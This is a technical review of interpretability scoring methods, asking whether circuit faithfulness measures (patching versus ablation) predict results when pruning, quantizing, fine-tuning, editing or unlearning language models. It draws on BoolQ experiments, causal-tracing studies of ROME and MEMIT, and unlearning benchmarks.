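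| Model | Names: patching | Names: ablation | Years: patching | Years: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.973 | 0.700 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 | 0.978 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.346 | 1.000 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.951 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| Phi-2 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.907 |

Patching faithfulness was at least 0.91 in all twelve cases, while ablation faithfulness ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. At the sparsity of 0.3 that Seth and colleagues used, a circuit keeps about 70% of the components, and the ablation test sets the other 30% to zero. CircuitKIT does the same when it prunes a model by 30%, before it deletes anything. The ablation column therefore shows how this first step of pruning affects one task's logit difference. For Gemma-2-2B on the names task, patching showed no sign of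 loss, but zeroing the same components left only a quarter of the behaviour.

Seth and colleagues found similar Gemma circuits when they repeated the search on different samples, so instability doesn't explain the low score. The circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.81, meaning that, on average, 81% of the components in either of two circuits were in both. Two random selections of 70% of the components would have an overlap of about 0.49 / 0.91 = 0.54. But the Gemma circuit outperformed a random selection of the same size by a factor of only 1.2, the smallest margin in the study.

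Seth and colleagues also compared six search methods on GPT-2 small, again using the names task. The last column shows how many of 15 heads from the published circuit were among each method's 15 highest-ranked components.

| Method | Patching | Ablation | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 |
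| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 |

EAP-GP averages gradients along a path that adapts to the model. It tied for first when tested by patching but came fifth when tested by ablation, while CD-T went from fourth to first. An engineer choosing between the two would therefore pick EAP-GP based on the patching test and CD-T based on the ablation test.

CD-T splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model. Its circuit was faithful on both measures, even though none of its top 15 components (12 MLP blocks and three heads) was in the published circuit. The mismatch is partly because the published circuit contains only heads, so a method that favours MLP blocks can't match much of it. The faithfulness scores were also measured on about 109 components, not just the top 15, so the published heads may appear further down CD-T's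 ranking.

Overlap with a published circuit is a poor criterion for pruning. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) zeroed all but a few chosen heads in a Llama model. On several languages, a selection called Near-zero preserved the most accuracy, but removing that selection from the full model did much less harm than removing the heads of the supposed circuit. The paper attributes such results to redundancy, or to the removal of heads that interfere with the task. Either would weaken the selection as an explanation, but the preserved accuracy would still be useful to an engineer.

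Finer components gave worse results under ablation. On Llama-3.2-1B, Seth and colleagues scored individual neurons and the separate channels of each head's output, and kept 825,754 of the 1,179,648 components. EAP's selection had a patching faithfulness of 0.89 and an ablation faithfulness of −0.35. Ablation changed the logit difference from the full model's 1.69 to −0.57, which means the wrong name had a higher logit than the right one. In another of their tests, a circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85% of the behaviour under patching and reversed it under zero ablation. Reporting negative scores as zero would make these reversals look like a loss of the behaviour.

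Zero ablation is the natural test for pruning, but it may also be useful for other interventions. In Seth and colleagues' audit, ablation faithfulness also tracked quantization results.

### States the model never met in training

The usual objection to zero ablation is that it puts a model into states that did not occur in training. If performance drops, the component may have been important, or the later layers may have processed an unfamiliar input poorly. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), notes an argument that patching is better in this respect because it sets a component only to values it would actually take. Patching can still produce an unfamiliar combination of activations, because some come from one prompt and the rest from another.

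Mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average, can also take a model outside its normal states. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this criticism but uses mean ablation because it yields much more complete circuits than patching.

Researchers who score image pixels met the same objection earlier. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a uniform colour, which reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the altered images differed from the classifier's training images, not because they lacked information.

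Remove and retrain (ROAR) deletes the pixels that a score ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered images, and checks whether accuracy falls further than it does after random deletion. In a test on artificial data, only four of the 16 inputs were informative, and the ranking put the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless inputs were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all the useless inputs, 75% of the total, were gone and removal of the informative ones began. On real images, many popular scores did no better than random choice.

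*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests of a score, though the computation it requires has confined it to small-scale use. But Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the accuracy a retrained model can reach depends on how much information the altered images still hold about their labels. If the original model relies heavily on pixels whose information is also available elsewhere in the image, removing them would reduce the retrained model's accuracy very little.

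The objection about unfamiliar states does not apply to pruning without repair, because a deployed model with 30% of its components deleted will be in those states on every input. Its users see the same damage whether it comes from missing information or from later layers mishandling unfamiliar inputs. Retraining a copy before the test would hide damage that the deployed model still has. However, if the engineer plans to retrain the pruned model, she should measure it after the same retraining, and if she plans to add back constants, she should add them before the test.

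### Logit differences, accuracy and other tasks

A test can remove components exactly as the intervention will and still mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. Suppose pruning halves every logit difference on the names task. If the corrupt baseline is zero, faithfulness is 0.5, but the model still ranks the right name higher wherever it did before. Or suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and the pruned model's are 9 and −1. The average is still 4, so faithfulness is 1.0, but the pruned model gets the second prompt wrong. The logit difference also ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If both names' logits fall by 10, their difference stays the same, but the model may output a different word.

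Mueller and colleagues argue that faithfulness has been serving two purposes, and they split it accordingly. If F(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, then

CPR = average of F(k) over k from 0 to 1

CMD = average of |1 − F(k)| over the same range

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits perform better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits depart from the full model in either direction, so lower is better. If a method's circuits score 1.2 at almost every size, its CPR is about 1.2 and its CMD about 0.2. A method whose circuits always score 1.0 has a CPR of 1.0 and a CMD of 0, so it ranks below the first method on CPR but above it on CMD. CPR is closer to what an engineer needs when she prunes for one task, but she will prune the model to a single size, so F at that size matters more to her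 than the average across sizes.

Perplexity on general text covers far more of what a model does, but it can barely change when the model loses a rare ability. If an ability affects one token in 1,000 and pruning raises the loss on those tokens by 5, each correct token becomes about 150 times less likely. The average loss rises by only 0.005, and perplexity by about 0.5%.

Importance scores from one task may not be specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, zeroed each circuit, and measured accuracy on all six tasks. For circuits identified with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Their conclusions held when they used averages instead of zeros. The circuits for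 different tasks shared many components, largely MLP blocks. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

The components that matter most for one task often matter for others too, but this overlap does not show that pruning with scores from a single task is safe. Li and Subramani removed the components that ranked highest, whereas pruning removes those that rank lowest. A component with a low score on all six tasks could still be essential to a seventh.

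## The same scores in pruning, quantization and fine-tuning

A direct way to test whether one set of scores suits several interventions is to use it for all of them on the same model. Seth and colleagues, who developed CircuitKIT at Lexsi Labs, did this in three studies with the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They pruned, quantized and fine-tuned it, and each time measured its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

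For *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) collected about 16,000 yes/no questions from Google searches and paired each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. One question is whether France has both a prime minister and a president. Many of the questions require some inference from the passage, and human annotators answer about 90% of them correctly.

Seth and colleagues computed the importance scores on 128 BoolQ examples and measured patching faithfulness on 300 held-out examples. They used a single random seed, 42, throughout.

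### Pruning

In the pruning study, Seth and colleagues set the lowest-scoring 30% of attention heads and MLP blocks to zero. They then measured accuracy on BoolQ and perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The intact model had an accuracy of 0.755 and a perplexity of 11.05. The accuracy column below is their retention figure multiplied by 0.755.

| Selector | Accuracy retention | Accuracy | Perplexity |
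|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1.027 | 0.775 | 93.6 |
| IBCircuit | 0.986 | 0.744 | 156.2 |
| EAP-GP | 0.927 | 0.700 | 56.0 |
| EAP | 0.866 | 0.654 | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | 0.571 | 0.431 | 35.5 |
| Random | 0.519 | 0.392 | 340,000 |
| CD-T | 0.502 | 0.379 | 1,406.6 |
| Magnitude | 0.501 | 0.378 | 3,335.1 |
| Wanda | 0.501 | 0.378 | 13,000 |

Taylor is a standard pruning score that uses a first-order estimate of the change in loss. Among the five selectors from circuit research, IBCircuit kept nearly all of the model's accuracy and CD-T kept about half. EAP-IG, which CircuitKIT recommends as its default, retained 57%, while the simpler EAP retained 87%. Magnitude and Wanda did no better than random selection. This may be weak evidence of how Wanda usually performs, because Wanda scores individual weights and this test used its scores to rank whole heads and MLP blocks.

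Across ten selectors, patching faithfulness was negatively correlated with retention (Spearman correlation −0.78, p = 0.010), so the selectors with the most faithful circuits tended to retain the least accuracy. The results table covers nine of the ten, and the faithfulness scores appear only in a scatter plot. In that plot, CD-T, Wanda and magnitude have high faithfulness but collapsed accuracy. IBCircuit is an exception, with high faithfulness and high retention.

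A selection can score well under patching even when removing everything else wrecks the model, because patching leaves in place whatever both prompts need.

### Models that always give the same answer

A retention of 0.50 sounds as if the model still has half its ability, but on BoolQ a model can get this score without reading the question. In the training set, 62.31% of the answers are "yes", and Clark and colleagues report that always choosing the more common answer gives an accuracy of 62%. If the test questions have the same balance, then for a model that starts at 0.755,

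always "no": 0.38 / 0.755 = 0.50

always "yes": 0.62 / 0.755 = 0.82

and tossing a coin gives 0.50 / 0.755 = 0.66.

The CD-T, magnitude and Wanda models all ended within 0.002 of the value for always answering "no". Magnitude and Wanda are unrelated scores, yet they produced the same retention to three decimal places, which would be unlikely if their models were still answering the questions. Seth and colleagues describe the outputs of the magnitude, Wanda and random models as degenerate. EAP-IG's model did slightly better, but its accuracy of 0.431 is below that of a coin toss and about what a model would get by ignoring the question and saying "yes" at random a fifth of the time.

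Only four selectors beat always answering "yes", and EAP did so by 3 percentage points. The intact model beat it by only 13.5 points. Taylor retained 115% of that margin, IBCircuit 92%, EAP-GP 59% and EAP 25%. IBCircuit leads EAP by 12 points on the original scale and by 67 points in the share of the margin retained.

When a model collapses toward one answer, which answer it favors can also change its place in the ranking. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) describes two pruned models that collapsed toward opposite answers on 100 BoolQ questions, about 70% of which had the correct answer "yes". Qwen3.5 0.8B answered "yes" only once and scored 31%. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered "yes" in every readable response and scored 53%, even with its unreadable responses counted as wrong.

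Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and on those whose correct answer is "no", reversed their order. The first model scored 50.7% and the second 37.9%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% if every response is readable, so a collapsed model gains nothing from picking the more common answer. *Large Models for Small Devices* recommends reporting balanced accuracy together with the share of readable answers and the balance of "yes" and "no" predictions.

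If the models pruned with CD-T, magnitude and Wanda had collapsed to "yes", their retention would have been 0.82, well above EAP-IG's, though they would have been just as unable to answer the questions. The correlation of −0.78 depends on where these models rank, and it counts the difference between 0.501 and 0.502 as a full rank. The collapse of some patch-faithful selections is still a real failure, but the order among the collapsed models carries almost no information.

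### Good answers and bad text

Perplexity has no such floor, and by this measure all nine pruned models were badly damaged. The model pruned with EAP-IG did best, but its perplexity was more than three times that of the intact model. The model pruned with IBCircuit had 14 times the intact model's perplexity, despite retaining 98.6% of its accuracy on BoolQ. The model pruned with Taylor answered slightly more questions correctly than the intact model, although its perplexity was more than eight times as high.

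Across the nine models in the table, lower perplexity tended to go with higher retention (rho = 0.59, calculated from the table), but this mostly reflects the difference between the ruined models and the rest. Among the five models with a perplexity below 1,000, the correlation was −0.8, and EAP-IG's model had the lowest perplexity but the worst BoolQ score. Five models are too few to establish a general trade-off, but they show that an engineer could choose a different selector depending on which measure she used.

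One possible reason is that a selector computed on BoolQ examples can keep what the model needs for BoolQ and discard much of the rest. Another is that choosing between two answers is easier for a model than writing one. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a model correctly dated the discovery of the Azores to around 1427. After pruning, it wrote "the 15th century", which the test counts as wrong, but it still chose the right date from a list of options. The first token of the right answer had fallen to third place in its predictions. The paper's explanation is that pruning lowers the rank of such answers without erasing them.

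A retention of 0.986 on BoolQ therefore does not mean that IBCircuit's model is fit for general use. Its perplexity of 156 might be acceptable in a yes-or-no classifier, although an engineer should first check how its answers split between yes and no. That perplexity is almost certainly too high for writing paragraphs.

### Quantization

In the quantization study, Seth and colleagues stored most weights with 3 bits and activations with 8. A fixed 5% stayed in floating point, the ordinary higher-precision format, and each selector determined which components these were. They tested nine selectors on two models in 45 combinations of settings, averaged the results for each selector, and correlated the nine averages.

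Patching faithfulness correlated weakly with accuracy retention (rho = +0.23, p = 0.55), while ablation faithfulness correlated much more strongly (rho = +0.73, p = 0.031). The two kinds of faithfulness correlated moderately with each other (rho = +0.53), whereas in pruning their correlation was −0.22.

Seth and colleagues say they expected the weak result for patching. They argue that quantization leaves every component working, so a ranking error can't do much harm. They say the result for ablation was stronger because setting a component to zero is more like a rounding error than swapping in another prompt's activation is.

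These two explanations are hard to combine. If ranking errors do no harm in quantization, no measure of a selector's quality should predict the outcome, but a correlation of +0.73 suggests that the choice of components did affect accuracy, at least slightly. The explanations could both be right if the selectors' retention figures differed by tiny amounts in a consistent order, because Spearman's rho would be the same whether the best and worst selectors were 0.1 or 50 points apart. The average retention for each of the nine selectors would settle this, but the paper does not give those figures. It reports only that circuit-guided protection did not do significantly worse than uniform precision.

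Lin and colleagues' AWQ experiments showed that ranking errors can also do significant damage at 3 bits. Seth and colleagues protected whole components instead of channels, so the errors may have done less damage in their study, but quantizing a model does not by itself make ranking errors harmless.

### Selective fine-tuning

In the third study, Seth and colleagues trained only the highest-scoring 30% of components, making three passes over 500 BoolQ questions. They compared this with training a random 30% and with training the whole model, and tested each version on 300 other questions.

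| Selector | Selected 30%: accuracy | Selected 30%: perplexity | Random 30%: accuracy | Random 30%: perplexity | Whole model: accuracy | Whole model: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 0.697 | 12.1 | 0.667 | 11.7 | 0.677 | 14.2 |
| Taylor | 0.690 | 11.6 | 0.663 | 13.9 | 0.663 | 20.6 |
| EAP-IG | 0.670 | 12.0 | 0.663 | 13.9 | 0.663 | 20.6 |
| EAP | 0.653 | 14.1 | 0.657 | 13.8 | 0.683 | 22.0 |

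EAP-IG and Taylor share the same random and whole-model runs, so those values repeat. The largest advantage over a random mask was IBCircuit's 3.0 points, or 9 questions out of 300. Across 16 comparisons (eight selectors on two models), the average difference between the selected and random masks was −0.001. Seth and colleagues report this as a null result.

The four selectors in the table had an average advantage of 1.5 points, so the other 12 comparisons must have averaged a disadvantage of about 0.6 points. Results also varied between the three separate whole-model runs, which involve no selector. Seth and colleagues say all conditions shared the same data and settings, yet accuracy in these runs ranged from 0.663 to 0.683 and perplexity from 14.2 to 22.0. A difference of 2 or 3 points between two masks is therefore hard to distinguish from the variation between runs.

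Restricting training to 30% of the components did protect the model's general ability. Perplexity stayed between 11.6 and 14.1 with either kind of mask, close to the original 11.05, while training the whole model raised it to between 14.2 and 22.0. Seth and colleagues conclude that freezing 70% of the model protects it, whichever components are frozen. The results fit this, but the study compared only training 30% and 100% of the components. The whole model may also have needed a lower learning rate than the masked versions to reach the same accuracy with less damage.

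Most of the improvement in accuracy could have come from the model learning to answer "yes" more often. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.413 under this study's test procedure, which is close to what it would get by almost always answering "no". The same model scored 0.755 in the pruning study. Always answering "yes" would get about 186 of the 300 questions right, and the fine-tuned models in the table got between 196 and 209 right.

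*Large Models for Small Devices* reports that a pruned Qwen2.5 model scored 71% after LoRA training, but it answered "yes" to 97 of the 100 questions, and its balanced accuracy was 52.6%. When Clark and colleagues trained models on the BoolQ training set alone, the best reached a similar 69.6%, and they called this approach relatively ineffective.

If the models mainly learned to prefer one answer, it is not surprising that any 30% of the components would be enough. Learning to prefer "yes" over "no" is a small change that many parts of a network could probably produce. The null result is therefore good evidence that these masks did not matter for this training run, but much weaker evidence that masks do not matter when a model has to learn something difficult.

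### Do ranking errors matter only in pruning?

Seth and colleagues give a single explanation for the three studies. Pruning requires choosing which components to keep and which to discard, so a ranking error cannot be undone. They say that quantization requires no such choice, and that fine-tuning depends on the size of the budget, not on the ranking within it.

This explanation doesn't quite match what they did, because the precision tiers and the training masks also divided the components into two groups. It works better as a claim about the components below the cutoff, which stop working only in pruning.

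In that form, the explanation has some support. Pruning and fine-tuning can be compared directly on perplexity, since both studies report it for the same model and text. Changing the selector moved the pruned model's perplexity from 35.5 to 340,000, while changing the mask in fine-tuning moved it only from 11.6 to 14.1. The choice of components clearly mattered more when the rest were deleted.

Accuracy gives weaker support. After pruning, the five circuit selectors had an average accuracy of 0.58, compared with 0.39 for random selection. But the randomly pruned model answered mostly "no". If it had always answered "yes", it would have scored 0.62, above the circuit selectors' average. In fine-tuning, the average difference between the circuit selectors and random selection was practically zero.

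These comparisons still do not isolate the effect of deletion, because the three interventions used different parts of the ranking: the lowest 30% of components for pruning, the top 5% for quantization and the top 30% for fine-tuning. A score can be accurate at one end of the ranking and poor at the other. Hanna and colleagues found something like this with EAP-IG, which identified the top connections better than EAP but did not rank the whole list better. EAP-IG's poor results in pruning could therefore reflect errors near the bottom of its ranking, which would not have shown up in the other two studies.

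An experiment could separate the two possibilities by applying different treatments to the same components. For each selector, a researcher would set the gates of the lowest-scoring 30% to 0.9, 0.5 and 0 in turn. If ranking errors are harmful because of deletion, the differences between selectors should be small at 0.9 and grow as the gates close. Large differences at 0.9 would need another explanation.

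The correlation between ablation faithfulness and pruning retention would also help. The pruning study ablated with zeros, so ablation faithfulness ought to predict the outcome better than patching faithfulness does. Seth and colleagues give this correlation for quantization but not for pruning. If the two correlations they do give for pruning, −0.78 and −0.22, come from the same ten selectors, the missing one could still be anywhere from about −0.44 to +0.78.

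### How uncertain the correlations are

With nine or ten selectors, even a strong correlation is imprecise. An approximate 95% confidence interval comes from transforming rho to

z = ½ ln((1 + rho) / (1 − rho))

which has a standard error of about 1.03 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of selectors. For rho = −0.78 and n = 10, z is −1.05 and the standard error is 0.39. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives an interval from −0.95 to −0.28. The intervals in the table are calculated in this way and do not come from Seth and colleagues.

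| Correlation | n | rho | p | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching faithfulness and pruning retention | 10 | −0.78 | 0.010 | −0.95 to −0.28 |
| Patching faithfulness and quantization retention | 9 | +0.23 | 0.55 | −0.53 to +0.79 |
| Ablation faithfulness and quantization retention | 9 | +0.73 | 0.031 | +0.10 to +0.94 |
| Patching and ablation faithfulness in quantization | 9 | +0.53 | 0.139 | −0.23 to +0.89 |

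The second interval is too wide to show that patching faithfulness is irrelevant to quantization, since it includes +0.73, the value for ablation faithfulness. A standard test for comparing two correlations that share a variable gives a p-value of about 0.11, so these data do not establish that ablation faithfulness is the better predictor, although it may well be.

EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP are variants of one method, so the ten selectors contain less information than ten unrelated ones would. The intervals don't account for this, because they assume the selectors are independent draws from a larger population.

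The rows also differ because the pruning figure comes from one model on one task, while each point in the quantization figures is an average over several settings. Averaging reduces the noise from individual runs, but it can also hide relationships that differ between models. If Seth and colleagues had averaged the pruning results in the same way, the correlation might have been much weaker.

The researchers probably chose the pruning result to illustrate a larger audit. The audit covered two models and two tasks, and they call the result they report the sharpest of the four combinations. If there were no real relationship in any of the four, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.010 or lower would be about 4%. The result would still be unusual, but less so than its p-value suggests. The ablation result is more fragile because it is one of three correlations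 reported for quantization, and multiplying its p-value by three, a common correction for multiple tests, gives 0.093.

More seriously, Seth and colleagues say that the correlation between patching faithfulness and pruning retention changes sign across tasks, so on at least one task the more faithful selections tended to prune better. They also say that the audit replicates qualitatively on Gemma-3-4B-IT and on a second task. Both statements can be true only if "qualitatively" means that faithfulness is still an unreliable guide to pruning, not that the correlation is still negative. They warn that −0.78 is not an estimate for models and tasks in general, and it doesn't justify choosing the least faithful circuit.

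The fine-tuning result has no published measure of spread, but its margin of error can be roughly estimated from the number of questions. An accuracy of 0.67 on 300 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points. For the difference between two such accuracies, the margin is about 7.5 points if they are independent, and averaging 16 independent differences would reduce it to just under 2 points. The actual margin may be smaller because the models answered the same questions, or larger because some comparisons shared a random mask. The data are therefore compatible with a small benefit from circuit selection, perhaps a point or two.

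None of these calculations accounts for the use of a single seed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits, and that fast approximations such as EAP add further error. Seth and colleagues found more stability than this suggests, with an average overlap of 0.80 to 0.92 between EAP-IG circuits from different samples on the names and years tasks. But they did not repeat the three intervention studies with new circuits, so we don't know how much a second seed would change EAP-IG's retention of 0.571.

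### The companion paper and the search for replications

Seth and colleagues report the larger audit in a separate paper, *Faithfulness is not actionability*, which was under review when they published the description of CircuitKIT. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public copy, so readers can't check the results for the other model and task, what the tenth selector is, or the retention of each selector after quantization.

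No one outside Lexsi Labs appears to have published a replication either. *AuditKIT* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer evaluation library from the same lab that can import results from CircuitKIT, but it does not repeat the comparison. The library includes a paired bootstrap, which the pruning study could have used to check whether the difference between two models' scores is larger than chance would produce. The method repeatedly resamples the questions that both models answered.

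The closest independent evidence is older and concerns only part of the claim. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) proposes judging a circuit by its accuracy on the task after the rest of the model is removed, a measure called functional faithfulness. Circuits from earlier patching-based methods did poorly on this measure. This supports the view that a good patching score does not guarantee a working pruned model. It does not show that better patching scores correlate with worse pruning results, and it does not cover quantization or fine-tuning.

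## Scores that choose where to edit or steer

Editing and steering act on a model's highest-scoring components and leave the others running, so a poor choice rarely ruins the model. But an edit may fail, change unrelated answers or be undone later. The score also has to predict how well changing a component will work, not the effect of removing it.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing applies patching to factual knowledge. It damages the input, restores one part of the computation, and measures how much of the right answer returns. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a prompt about which city the Space Needle is in.

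1. Run the model on the prompt and save the output of every layer at every token. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite one layer's output at one token with the saved value. The later layers then compute from the restored value.
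4. Record how much of the probability returns, and do the same for every other token and layer.

The result is often expressed as a fraction:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

If restoring one layer brought the probability back to 0.30, that layer's tracing effect would be 0.299 / 0.922 = 0.32. Restoring several neighbouring layers at once recovers more of the probability, so researchers usually do that. With a block of five, the effect recorded for layer 6 comes from restoring layers 4 to 8.

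Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where their methods, ROME and MEMIT, should edit. The average effect over many facts was largest for MLP blocks in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They concluded that these blocks store facts, so ROME edits one of them. ROME's default layer in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, is layer 6.

Researchers have also treated a successful edit as proof that they had found the right place. Hase and colleagues object that the same edit might have worked elsewhere, so its success doesn't show that the place was necessary or the best one.

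### Do tracing effects predict successful edits?

An average over many facts can hide large differences between them. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, many had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. If tracing is a good guide, an edit at layer 6 should work best on facts whose largest tracing effects are at that layer.

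The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true fact with a false answer for the edit to insert. Hase and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, then used ROME to edit each one separately at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88 / 0.98 = 0.90.

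At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In regressions by Hase and colleagues, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

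These figures partly reflect how easily ROME succeeds. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Choosing one of those other layers instead of layer 6 would therefore lower the average by about 3 points at most, which leaves little variation for an interpretability score to predict. The large figure for layer choice may mostly reflect failures at the last layer.

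But tracing also did poorly on the paraphrase score, where there was more to explain. This score measures whether the edit still works when the question is worded differently. For ROME, layer choice explained 27.9% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 30.3%.

The best layer to edit also depends on how success is measured. Hase and colleagues had GPT-J write short descriptions of each subject before an edit, then measured how much less likely those descriptions became under the edited model. This detects edits that change the model's knowledge of a subject as a whole. Later layers generally did better on this measure, while earlier layers did better on most of the others.

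### Making the edit resemble the trace

Inserting a false answer is different from restoring a true one, as tracing does, so Hase and colleagues also tried four editing problems closer to tracing. A prompt might ask, for example, which country the Autonomous University of Madrid is in. They tested ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, one on a single layer and one on five adjacent layers. The table gives the range across these four methods for layer choice, and the most that tracing added for any of them.

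| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variation explained by layer | Most added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2% |
| Tracing reversal | Restore the answer given to the noisy prompt | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5% |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3% |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1% |
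| Fact forcing | Make the model answer "Spain" to the noisy prompt | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2% |

Fact forcing is the closest match to causal tracing, because both start from the noisy prompt and try to recover the true answer. With five layers fine-tuned, layer choice explained 63.4% of the variation. Adding tracing raised this by 3.2 percentage points to 66.6%, which is about 9% of what layer choice had left unexplained. The relationship is statistically clear but weak, and fact forcing has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, Hase and colleagues recommend ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer.

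The results were much the same in a second model, GPT-2 XL, and on a second dataset. Restricting the analysis to 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers made no real difference. Replacing tracing with zero ablation of the MLP outputs also made no real difference, perhaps because editing changes those outputs without removing them.

The 2023 study tested short English prompts on models with at most 6 billion parameters. It tested layers, so it provides little evidence about scores for smaller components such as neurons.

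### Overriding a fact without erasing it

One explanation from Hase and colleagues is that an edit can override information that another layer supplies. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the logit of "Spain" and no other layer affects the answer. An editor could replace that contribution with one that adds 8 to "Sweden", putting "Sweden" ahead by 8. Or she could leave layer 5 alone and make layer 9 add 8 to "Sweden", putting it ahead by 5. If "Spain" and "Sweden" are the only possible answers, the probability of "Sweden" is 0.9997 after the first edit and 0.993 after the second. Tracing correctly identifies layer 5, but the rewrite score is nearly the same for both edits.

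Hase and colleagues summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this would be surprising, because later layers need the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a transformer.

Their other explanation is that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, but the weights there may not be the best ones to change. On this view, a trace can be accurate and still not help in choosing a layer to edit, and a successful edit is not additional evidence for the trace.

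In the example, the edit at layer 9 leaves the contribution to "Spain" in place, so anything that weakens or bypasses the edit could bring the old answer back. Editing the right location may therefore matter more when a change has to last, even if it doesn't affect the rewrite score.

### Where localization helped

Unlearning tries to make a lasting change to a model, removing some knowledge while preserving everything else. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of choosing which components to train. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two sets of facts, CounterFact and a list of which sports 1,567 athletes play.

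Causal tracing and attribution patching both score components by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues suspected that these methods tend to give high scores to components that extract an answer and put it into the required format, so editing those components would leave the stored knowledge intact. They instead searched for the MLP layers that look up facts. For the athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. For CounterFact, they first found the components that write the answer to the output, then the MLP blocks that most affect the answer through those components.

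They then fine-tuned only the chosen components to give new answers, keeping the number of parameters equal across the lookup layers, the output-based selections and a random selection. Their tests included multiple-choice questions, which ask for the fact in a different form. They also retrained the edited model on the original answers for half of the edited facts and checked whether the original answers for the other half came back.

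Edits to the lookup layers were more robust in these tests and had fewer side effects. Edits guided by output-based scores often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which supports Hase and colleagues' doubts about tracing. Training all the MLP blocks or a random set of them also did worse than training the lookup layers, so the advantage did not come simply from editing MLP blocks. But finding the lookup layers took manual analysis, and the classifiers worked only because there were few possible sports.

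### A test with known storage locations

Checking where a model stores a fact is difficult because comparing localization methods shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, split into six groups. Text about each group could update only 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random for that group. They designated three groups for the models to forget and three to retain.

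They tested three existing unlearning methods and an "oracle", a simple gradient method that could change only the weights assigned to the groups to be forgotten. They measured precision as the probability that a method changed a random assigned weight more, or in a more telling direction, than a random other weight, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 and the oracle scored 0.915.

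SimNPO nevertheless suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle, though it did more damage to the model's general abilities. The oracle's suppression of email addresses lasted best. When Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on details of other people and then asked about the forgotten ones 200 times each, the oracle's model leaked the fewest addresses. But SimNPO held up equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers when treated with another method, MemFlex.

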